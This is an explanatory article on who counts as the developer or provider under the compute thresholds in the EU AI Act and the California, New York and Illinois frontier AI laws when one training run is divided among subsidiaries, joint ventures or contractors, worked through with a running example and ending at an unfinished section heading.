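# Who counts as the developer when a frontier training run is divided among affiliates, joint ventures and contractors

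## How one training run comes to be shared among several companies

The European Union and several US states regulate the most capable AI models according to how much computation went into training them. Above a set amount, the developer has duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The rule is easy to apply when one company designs the model, owns the computers and sells the result. It is harder to apply when two subsidiaries of one group train the model in turn, when partners train it through a joint venture, or when a customer pays someone else to do the work. A regulator then has to decide which company or companies the computation should be attributed to.

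### What training compute is and how developers estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in operations per second would then be the car's speed.

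The total is normally an estimate, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to reach it. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

Chips never run at their peak speed for long. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI uses a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second for one common Nvidia chip. It assumes that developers achieve 15 to 35% of that peak in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. The other way to estimate a training run's computation uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word)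 in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates, because a wide gap between them may indicate a false declaration.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general knowledge from a very large and varied body of data. Fine-tuning then refines it on a smaller set of specially prepared examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Everything after pre-training is often called "post-training". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations but differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. A training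 run is easy to divide because each stage ends with a file of parameter values, which one company can hand to another to continue the training.

Until recently, companies had little to gain from dividing a training run by stage, because pre-training took nearly all the compute. In the three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. By January 2026, the chip industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) were describing the leading labs as focused on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. Dividing a run between pre-training and post-training can now leave a large amount of compute in each part.

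There is still no agreed standard for what counts toward training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles to help companies and jurisdictions count compute in the same way, but does not recommend a threshold.

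### The two thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. The model's provider, broadly the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

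The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill with the same threshold, but current laws in California, New York and Illinois use it. They place duties on whoever trained a model above 10^26 operations, and heavier duties where the developer's corporate group has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

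Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that pace, a developer would cross the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 in about a year and a half. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 and none known above 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 too, because they think the lower one catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

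Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards, at least in principle. It is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold works best for selecting models to examine more closely. These arguments concern models, but a duty has to fall on someone, usually a company.

### Why a company is separate from its owner

A company is a legal person that signs contracts, owns property and owes debts in its own name. A parent that holds every share in a subsidiary does not own the subsidiary's computers and ordinarily does not owe its debts. Subsidiaries of the same parent, called sister companies, are separate from each other in the same way. Courts disregard this separation only in unusual circumstances, such as fraud. So when a statute puts a duty on the person who does a certain thing, the duty falls on the company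 that did it, and applies to a parent or sister company only if the statute or another rule of law extends it.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, uses the name "SpaceX" for Space Exploration Technologies Corp. together with its consolidated subsidiaries, and reports a single revenue figure for the group, $18.7 billion for 2025. The group is one business for accounting purposes, but under company law each company in it is a separate legal person, including xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

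### Four ways to share the work

SpaceX also provides the best current example of *affiliates*, companies under common control, working on one model. Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, reports in *Introducing Grok 4.7* that it trained the model "jointly with SpaceXAI" on a new and larger base model, with a longer run of reinforcement learning than before. SpaceXAI is the trade name of XAI LLC, and SpaceX acquired the xAI business in February 2026. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August, as Verdict reported, so SpaceX owned both developers when Grok 4.7 came out. Cursor does not say which company ran which stage.

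The two companies had been working together for months by then. In June, before the purchase closed, The National (2026) quoted SpaceX's statement that it had been "jointly training" a model with Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, presents that model as the first of a new family from both companies. Cursor was then still a "soon-to-be subsidiary" (Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, two days before the deal closed, lists pre-training, then "supplemental training" that drew partly on Cursor's anonymised workflow data, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Over one summer the two unrelated companies became members of one group, while their work seems to have continued much as before. A legal test that depends on common ownership could therefore treat Grok 4.5 and Grok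 4.7 differently.

In a *joint venture*, two or more partners set up a company that they own together, and each contributes money, staff or machines. Partners can also cooperate by contract without forming a new company. A project between the French developer Mistral AI and the chip maker Nvidia appears to be of this second kind. Nvidia announced that the two would develop a base model together and train it on Nvidia's own cloud service, and that other members of their coalition would supply data, evaluations and expertise for post-training.

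*Rented computers* are a simpler case. A compute provider owns or runs the data centre, and a customer uses the machines to train its own model. In April 2026, when Cursor was still independent, it described its training efforts as "bottlenecked by compute" and announced that its team would use xAI's Colossus data centre to get past this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also rents capacity at Colossus and its successor, for which it will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a SpaceX disclosure quoted by Willison (2026). That contract is weaker evidence of rented training, since The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity will go mainly to inference, the running of finished models for users. It does show that a compute provider can also be a rival developer, since SpaceX was training its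 own Grok 5 at the second site.

In the last case, a *contractor* carries out the whole run for a customer, who pays for the model and takes delivery of it. SpaceX's original agreement with Cursor partly fits this description. It gave SpaceX the right either to buy Cursor or to pay it $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP (2026). Fortune (2026) described the $10 billion arrangement as a collaboration that paired Cursor's expertise with SpaceX's supercomputer. The money would have paid for development work, but the run would not have been wholly the contractor's because SpaceX was supplying the computing power.

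### Why companies divide the work

The reasons on public record are commercial, and the first is money. SpaceX's AI segment spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025 against revenue of $3.2 billion. Few young AI companies could cover that gap without a rich parent company, a partner or a data-center landlord. Chips and people who know how to use them are also scarce. The Decoder described the Cursor purchase as an exchange of compute for talent, in which Cursor gained access to SpaceX's chips and xAI, which had lost dozens of engineers, gained a team.

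Geography and tax also lead groups to divide a training run among several companies. SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, Cursor grew in San Francisco, and the first Colossus data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee. Groups commonly set up a separate company for each large site so that lenders can take security over that site alone. They also commonly place research and intellectual property where the tax treatment is favourable. A buyer often keeps an acquired company as a subsidiary because merging it into the parent would mean redoing its contracts.

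A developer might also divide a run to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation, much as someone might break up a bank deposit to stay under a reporting limit. There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone splitting a training run to escape an AI law. The motive may make little difference to how the tests apply, because an innocent reorganisation can divide the compute just as effectively as a deliberate scheme.

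### A running example

Suppose a parent company, P, has $2 billion in yearly revenue and owns two subsidiaries, A and B, which have no revenue. A pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and passes it to B, which adds 6×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Both rent their machines from C, an unrelated compute provider. Training takes 1.5×10^26 operations in total, which is above the American threshold of 10^26, but neither A nor B reaches that threshold alone.

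Based on Epoch AI's figures, if A achieves 30% of peak speed on the chip described above, its share of the run would take about 84 million chip-hours, or 70 days on 50,000 chips. If B achieves 10%, its share would take about 169 million chip-hours. B would then pay for twice as much machine time as A while performing two-thirds as many operations, so it would rank above A under a rule that counts spending but below A under one that counts compute.

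Two variants change the relationships and leave the model as it was.

| Case | Who does the training | How the companies are related | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | A pre-trains, B adds reinforcement learning | P owns both A and B | C's, rented |
| Variant 1 | A and B, through a joint venture | A and B are independent and each own 50% of the venture | C's, rented |
| Variant 2 | C carries out the whole run | P is C's paying customer | C's own |

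Any legal test for these cases has to determine how much compute went into the model and, separately, which person that compute is attributed to.

Whether the model crosses the American threshold depends on which training stages count. The model took 1.5×10^26 operations with reinforcement learning included, but only 9×10^25 if pre-training alone counts, which would keep it under the threshold even if P did everything itself in a single company. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the 2023 executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all, and they proposed counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. B's contribution is 67% of A's, so it would count under their proposal. In the EU, the model crosses the threshold however the work is divided, because either stage alone exceeds 10^25.

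With the total settled at 1.5×10^26 operations, no company in the main example reaches the 10^26 threshold if each answers only for the operations it performed itself. If the whole group's operations are attributed to the parent, P reaches it. If they are attributed to the owner of the machines, C reaches it, although C designed nothing and may not know what its customers were building. In Variant 1, A and B have no parent to which a regulator could attribute the total, so the candidates are the joint venture and its two equal owners. In Variant 2, one company performed every operation, but it did so to order, and the model belongs to P.

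## The test in California, New York and Illinois: who trained the model

Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI models, and each puts its duties on a "frontier developer". California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026, using California's law as a model, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of December 2026, only California's definition is in force.

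A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The $500 million revenue test, which adds heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer. In the running example, P's $2 billion in revenue therefore matters only if A, B or P itself meets the basic definition.

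### What makes a model a frontier model

California's law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "foundation model" as a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define both terms in nearly the same words.

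Under all three laws, the total includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". B's reinforcement learning therefore counts, whereas it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted under the 2023 executive order.

The earlier model does not have to be a frontier model. A's base model is a "preceding foundation model", so the total covers both stages and comes to 1.5×10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, the finished model is a frontier model in all three states, but it is much less clear that anyone is its frontier developer.

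### The person's own compute

California defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It also requires that the person itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to pass the 10^26 threshold. New York copied both conditions.

When one company does all the work, the second condition adds nothing, because the company's compute and the model's compute are the same. In a divided training run they differ, and neither A nor B meets the condition by its own work. Compute that A or B uses for other models does not count toward the threshold, because the condition covers only the compute used to train this model.

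A regulator also cannot add A's figure to B's just because P owns both. Each law defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. The revenue test mentions affiliates, but the compute clauses do not. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate, because a legislature that wrote "together with its affiliates" for revenue could have written the same for compute. It may equally be an oversight, since the drafters probably had in mind a single company that trains its own models.

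The second condition sensibly protects small companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The start-up has, in a sense, trained a model whose total compute exceeds the threshold. Without the second condition, it would arguably have the same basic reporting duties as the laboratory that did nearly all the training.

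The words "intends to use" cover a developer whose run is still under way. If A plans to perform all 1.5×10^26 operations itself, it is a frontier developer from the start. If it then stops at 9×10^25 and passes the model to B, it is unclear whether A still is one. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, takes the view that a company that once qualifies for a model stays under the law for that model, even if its compute later falls below the threshold, but the definition has no express rule on this. A's early planning documents could therefore matter as much as the training it actually did.

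Illinois defines a frontier developer as "a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. The definition omits the express condition about what the person has used or intends to use. On the simplest reading, the threshold applies only to the model, so a company that trains a frontier model qualifies however small its share of the work.

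"Using" could also describe how the person trains, in which case B would still need 10^26 operations of its own and Illinois law would be close to California's. This reading fits the courts' preference for interpretations in which every phrase adds something. If the phrase merely describes the model, it adds nothing, because the term "frontier model" already contains the threshold. But Illinois left out the express condition in the California and New York laws, even though it modelled its act largely on them, as Morrison Foerster notes. That omission makes the model-only reading more likely, although that reading would expose the start-up as well.

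No company in the main example is certain to be a frontier developer in any of the three states. The case for treating each candidate as one depends on a different argument.

| Possible frontier developer | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A, which pre-trained with 9×10^25 operations | No, because it used too little itself | Perhaps, because it began the training of what became a frontier model |
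| B, which added 6×10^25 operations | Only if A's operations count as B's | Probably, because it trained the finished model |
| P, which performed none | Only if P "initiated" the training and its subsidiaries' use counts as its own | Perhaps, if directing a run amounts to initiating it |
| A, B and P as a group | Perhaps in New York, through its definition of "person"; probably not in California | Perhaps, through a similar definition |

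### Whether B inherits A's compute

In California and New York, B's position depends on what it means to have "used" enough compute. On one reading, A's operations count toward B's total. The person must have used enough computing power to meet the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those specifications arguably include the clause on what to count. That clause includes the original training run without specifying who must have performed it. Because B modified a preceding foundation model, its total would be A's original run plus its own work, or 1.5×10^26 operations.

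Some commentators describe the threshold in a way that supports this reading. Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, counts compute from initial training and later modifications together. The law firm Nelson Mullins advises companies to list every foundation model that they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and to estimate the cumulative compute of each. If B followed that advice, it would record 1.5×10^26 and conclude that the law applied to it. But neither commentator discusses training stages performed by different companies, and the law firm's definition of a frontier developer leaves out the condition about the person's own compute. They may have been summarising only the ordinary case.

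On the other reading, only the operations B itself used count toward B's total. The counting clause then covers all the operations behind the model, while the second condition covers only those the person used. If B inherited A's operations, the second condition would not exclude anyone who builds on a large enough earlier model, and the start-up that used 10^22 operations would be a frontier developer. That is a strong reason to keep the two counts separate.

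The legislative record offers some support for this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing less than three weeks before the governor approved the bill, describes a frontier developer as someone who "has access to the level of compute required". This is looser than the enacted wording because it covers compute a person could have used but didn't, and either A or B might have been able to rent more machines than it did. But it still treats compute as a resource of the person, not as part of the model's history. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) likewise includes the person's own compute in its summary of California's definition.

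SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model as well as for a new one. *More on SB 53*, a blog post critical of the bill, asks "But modified by whom?" and proposes an extra sentence to deal with unaffiliated third parties. The counting clause has the same weakness. It refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, but California defines only "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and whether a company is either one may be in dispute.

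The separate reading seems stronger in California and New York, but it can leave a gap even when one company clearly crosses the threshold. Suppose A pre-trains a model with 1.1×10^26 operations and B adds 4×10^25. A is a frontier developer, but handing the model to B for more training is probably not a deployment, because the laws exclude transfers whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. B then releases the finished model but is not a frontier developer. Unless a court attributes B's release to A, neither company owes a transparency report for the model the public uses.

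### Whether the parent "initiated" the training

P performed no operations, so it did not train the model in the ordinary sense. It may still have "initiated the training", a phrase that none of the three laws defines. If P's board approved the project, set the model's size and decided when A should hand it to B, then in everyday English P has a better claim to have initiated the training than the engineers at A who started the job.

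California's wording suggests a narrower meaning, though. "Has trained" pairs naturally with "has used", for a finished run, and "initiated the training" pairs with "intends to use", for a run still in progress. If so, "initiated the training" brings a developer under the law before its run ends, but does not cover someone who has another company do the training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have read it this way, since its analysis paraphrases the words as "has trained, or plans to train".

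However, a legislature concerned only with timing could have written "has begun to train". "Initiated the training of" fits someone who gets a project started, whether or not they run the machines. It would also be odd if a company could design a model, order its training and escape the definition by having a subsidiary do the computation. Either reading is possible, and the result may depend on how closely P was involved.

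In California and New York, P must also have used the compute or intend to use it, so even the wider meaning is not enough there. A regulator would have to argue that P used C's machines through its subsidiaries. That argument is possible because companies always act through others, including their employees. But A and B signed the rental contracts, and owning a subsidiary's shares does not normally make its acts the parent's own. The argument would be strongest if A and B had few staff and P's engineers gave the instructions, and weak if P were a holding company that did little beyond appointing directors and approving budgets.

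On the model-only reading, the Illinois regulator can stop after the first step, so it can more easily treat P as a frontier developer. The same is true of A, which performed the first 9×10^25 operations of a run that ended at 1.5×10^26. If A knew that B would continue, it arguably initiated the training of a frontier model. If A had no such plan and sold B a finished base model, the argument would be much weaker. This model could have three frontier developers in Illinois even though it has none in California.

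### When several companies count as one person

New York's text offers another way to reach the same result. The New York State Senate's amended text defines "person" to include individuals, many kinds of company, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois has almost the same list. If A, B and P are such a group, the group is itself a person that trained the model and used 1.5×10^26 operations. It then meets both of New York's conditions, and no one has to decide whether B inherited A's compute or whether P initiated anything.

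Unrelated companies that agree to train one model together could also be a group acting in concert, because this route does not depend on ownership. The result under the group definition would be the same for models like Grok 4.5, from before SpaceX bought Cursor, and Grok 4.7, from after, assuming both exceeded the threshold and the law was in force.

It is uncertain how broadly a court would read "acting in concert", which the laws do not define. The phrase comes at the end of a list of organisations, which suggests that the group should have some organisation of its own and not just a common project. The definition of an affiliate also assumes that each company in a corporate group is a separate person, since otherwise one could not control another. If P and its subsidiaries were always one person, there would be little need to add the affiliates' revenue separately, except to include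 companies in the group that have nothing to do with AI.

The same phrase appears in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and again in New York's original bill of 2025. Drafters may have copied the definition from one bill to the next without considering training runs divided among sister companies. A court would still have to apply the words as enacted. A group also has no website or officers of its own, so a regulator would need to decide which member must file the report.

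SB 53's definitions section does not define "person". The word must include companies, since the persons in question have affiliates and annual revenues. California's Civil Code has a general definition that covers corporations as well as human beings, but even if it applied here, it would add nothing about groups. Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, which had group language in its definition of "person", so a company could argue that the legislature had that language available and chose not to use it. A vetoed bill is weak evidence of what a later law means, but a regulator who wanted to treat A, B and P as one person would have no text to cite.

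### How two earlier bills named the developer

SB 1047 defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute worth more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and also became a developer. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes the test for fine-tuning as "your own additional compute".

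This rule is clear if the first company has already crossed the threshold. If A had pre-trained with 1.1×10^26 operations, B's 6×10^25 would have been twice the fine-tuning threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, B's 169 million chip-hours would have cost $338 million, far above $10 million. Both companies would have been developers, but the start-up that used 10^22 operations would not.

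The rule fails in the main example. The fine-tuning threshold applied only to work on covered models, and A's model, trained with only 9×10^25 operations, is not one. To cover the example, California would have had to treat both stages as one "initial training" by a group acting in concert. SB 53 handles this case better because its counting clause refers to any preceding foundation model, whatever its size. But it has no separate threshold for the second company's contribution, which is why the dispute about inherited compute arises.

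New York's original bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The second condition depended on spending rather than the number of operations. At $2 per chip-hour, A would have spent $168 million and B $338 million, so both would have met that condition.

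But A and B would have had to be training a frontier model, and the bill had no clause on counting later modifications. It also counted only the cost of compute in the "final training run". A and B could have argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning were two separate runs, neither of which reached 10^26 operations. A spending test is better than California's at covering companies that each do a large part of the work, but only if the law first adds the parts together to decide what the model is.

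Under the original bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient also became the large developer in its place. This rule would have been useful where one company trains a model and another releases it, but it could have been easy to manipulate within a corporate group. A parent could have moved the duties to a subsidiary with no money, or left them with the company that trained the model by having that company keep a single right.

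Another rule covered distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it used far fewer than 10^26 operations. If A had trained a frontier model and B had spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it into a cheaper product, B's product would have fallen under the law.

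Governor Hochul and legislative leaders then took California's law as their framework, JD Supra reported. The 2026 text repealed the earlier definitions and has neither the distillation rule nor the rule on transfers. A company that buys a finished frontier model and releases it unchanged has not trained it, so it is not a frontier developer under any of the three current laws unless it initiated the training.

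### Who can change the definitions

In California, the legislature now decides whether to change the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but amendments removed that power before the bill passed. Instead, the California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

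The department must consider federal and international standards and consult universities, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department may look beyond compute and revenue to criteria such as a model's capabilities. It could also recommend a much smaller change, extending the second condition to compute that "the person or its affiliates" had used. A and B would then both satisfy that condition in the main example, though a joint venture between unrelated companies might still fall outside it.

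The question of which companies the policies should cover was still open in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the design choices California faces at the start of implementation.

New York may have more room to act without new legislation. Its amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law and includes a section on rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to the definitions, the office could explain when companies are "acting in concert" or whose operations count. Starting in 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency has a similar duty starting in 2029.

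## The test in the European Union: who puts the model on the market

In the European Union, a company has duties because it put a model on the market, whereas in California, New York and Illinois it has them because it trained one. The AI Act, whose current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the responsible party the "provider". Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

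This definition applies regardless of who ran the computers. P's best argument in California, that it performed no operations, fails in the EU if P releases the finished model there under its own name, because P had the model developed.

The words "places it on the market" can be read as applying only to a company that has others develop a model, in which case A and B would each be a provider simply for doing development work. This reading has little practical effect because Article 2 applies the Act only to providers that place models on the market in the Union. A company that trains a model without placing it on the EU market therefore has no provider duties on either reading.

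### A rule from product-safety law

The AI Act takes this wording from EU law on physical goods. A 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product laws defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The AI Act replaces "manufactures" with "develops". With goods, the rule saves a regulator from tracing the supply chain. The company named on the box chose its suppliers and can write safety requirements into their contracts.

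For medical devices, the rule can apply even to a company that obtains the finished product entirely from another firm. According to *Virtual manufacturing of medical devices*, a British government guide that covers devices with the EU's CE mark, such a company takes on the legal responsibilities for the product when it puts its own name and address on it.

This scheme fits language models less well than it fits thermometers. A manufacturer finishes a thermometer before selling it, but developers often keep training a model after release, and another company can train a copy further. EU regulators therefore had to decide when further training produces a new model and who that model's provider is.

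### The Commission's cases

The European Commission set out its answers in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

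If one company develops a model for another, which then places it on the market, the customer is the provider. If a company uploads its model to an online repository that someone else hosts, the company, not the host, is the provider. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. This includes offering it as a download, through an application programming interface (API) that lets customers use it on the developer's servers, in a chatbot or phone app, or as a copy on a customer's own machines.

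The running example leaves open who releases the model, and in the EU the outcome depends on that.

| Who releases the model in the EU | Provider | Training compute behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| P, for which A and B both worked | P | 1.5×10^26 |
| A, after B added its stage on A's behalf | A | 1.5×10^26 |
| A releases its base model, then an independent B trains it further and releases its own version | A for the base model, B for the new version | 9×10^25 for A's, 1.5×10^26 for B's |
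| P, after C carried out the whole run to order (Variant 2) | P | 1.5×10^26 |

Every model in the table is above 10^25 operations, so each provider also has the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

Suppose A trains a model without meaning to do business in Europe and supplies it to an unrelated company in the United States, which builds it into a chatbot and launches the chatbot in the EU. The Commission still regards the model as placed on the EU market, with A as its provider. A can avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the chatbot company then becomes the provider of a model it did not train. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, lists this case among the additions to the final version.

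The exclusion makes sense between unrelated companies, since a developer should not be responsible for a market that it has closed to its customers. Between sister companies, it might let P choose which subsidiary has the duties. A could exclude the EU in its agreement with B, and B would then become the provider when it launched its product there, even though it might have few staff and no records of the pre-training. The Commission's text has no special rule for companies in the same group.

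### Whose operations count

In California, the hardest question about B was whether A's operations count as B's. For the EU, the European Commission gives one answer for work done for the provider and another for a company that starts from someone else's model.

The first concerns what counts as a single model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. If companies A and B both work for the eventual provider, A's pre-training and B's reinforcement learning are two stages of one model, and the provider has to count both.

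The second covers a model that starts from existing parameter values, or weights. Its developer has to include the compute that went into those weights. An independent B that began with A's weights would therefore count 1.5×10^26 operations toward its model, although it performed only 6×10^25 itself.

Dividing the run is therefore a poor way to escape the EU threshold. Splitting a run of 1.5×10^26 operations between two companies is enough to keep each company's own work below the American threshold of 10^26, but keeping it below the EU's 10^25 would require at least sixteen companies to train the model in turn. Even then, each company's total would include the operations of those before it, so the running total would pass 10^25 during the second company's turn.

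The count also includes compute that does not update the model's parameters. If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must include the compute used to generate that data. A developer that generates 100 samples and discards all but the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If P had another subsidiary that only generated private training data for B, that subsidiary's compute would count too.

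The Commission does not count compute toward the total if it was used for safety testing, failed experiments whose results the developer discards, or training separate models that score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation.

The distillation exclusion can keep a model from a divided run below the EU threshold. Suppose B trains a smaller model from scratch on the outputs of A's model, using 5×10^24 operations in all. A's 9×10^25 operations are not counted, so B's model is below the threshold, although it may be able to do much of what A's can. New York's original bill had a special rule for this situation. In the EU, the Commission would have to use its power to designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities. If B was working for A, the Commission could perhaps also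 argue that B was only continuing to develop A's model, since the guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends.

Providers may use any method of estimating compute that they judge accurate to within 30%. They should make the estimate before pre-training starts, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. At the pace assumed in the running example, A would pass 10^25 operations about eight days into its 70-day run. If the plan is for P to release the model, P should track the compute.

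### The one-third rule

Most people who modify a model change it only slightly, and the European Commission did not want to make all of them providers. It considers an independent company the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

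The threshold is a third of A's 9×10^25 operations, or 3×10^25. B used 6×10^25, so it becomes a provider if it is independent. The permitted errors would not change this result. If A's true figure were 30% higher than its estimate and B's 30% lower, B would have used 4.2×10^25 operations against a threshold of 3.9×10^25. Because A's model already counted as a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too, and B therefore has additional duties. B's technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only its modification.

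If B worked for A, B would not become a provider. B's operations would be part of A's model, and A would have to assess the risks of the whole model.

The start-up's 10^22 operations are far below a third, so it has no provider duties for the model. The EU rule suits divided runs better than California's condition on a developer's own compute, because it exempts the start-up without requiring a company in B's position to pass the full threshold alone.

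But because the threshold is relative, a company can make a large contribution without becoming a provider. If an independent B had added 2×10^25 operations, twice the amount that triggers the systemic-risk presumption for a whole model, it would still have used less than a third of A's compute and would probably not be a provider. A would remain responsible for the model it released, but not for B's changes to it.

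The rule may also miss changes that take little compute. If post-training took 20% of R1's total compute, as estimated earlier, DeepSeek used a quarter as much compute for it as for the training before it. An independent company doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third threshold, even though post-training gave R1 the reasoning ability it became known for. The Commission calls the figure "indicative", so it could still find a significant change in such a case. But the Commission's question-and-answer page presents the figure more like a fixed rule, and a company that relied on that page would have some reason to complain.

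It is also unclear who becomes a provider when several companies train a model in turn, because the guidelines do not define the "original model" in that case. Suppose sixteen independent companies each perform a sixteenth of the run. If the original is the first company's model, each later company adds as much compute as went into the original and becomes a provider. If the original is whatever model the company received, the second company adds 100% and the third 50%, but the fourth adds exactly a third, which is not enough, and every later share is smaller. Thirteen companies would then not become providers under this rule. This is an unlikely way to train a model, but a series of smaller additions to an open model is quite plausible.

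If a modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the amount of compute above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language as general-purpose. The rule is therefore stricter in the running example if B lacks the figure, since its threshold falls from 3×10^25 to about 3.3×10^24.

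### Models that stay inside a group

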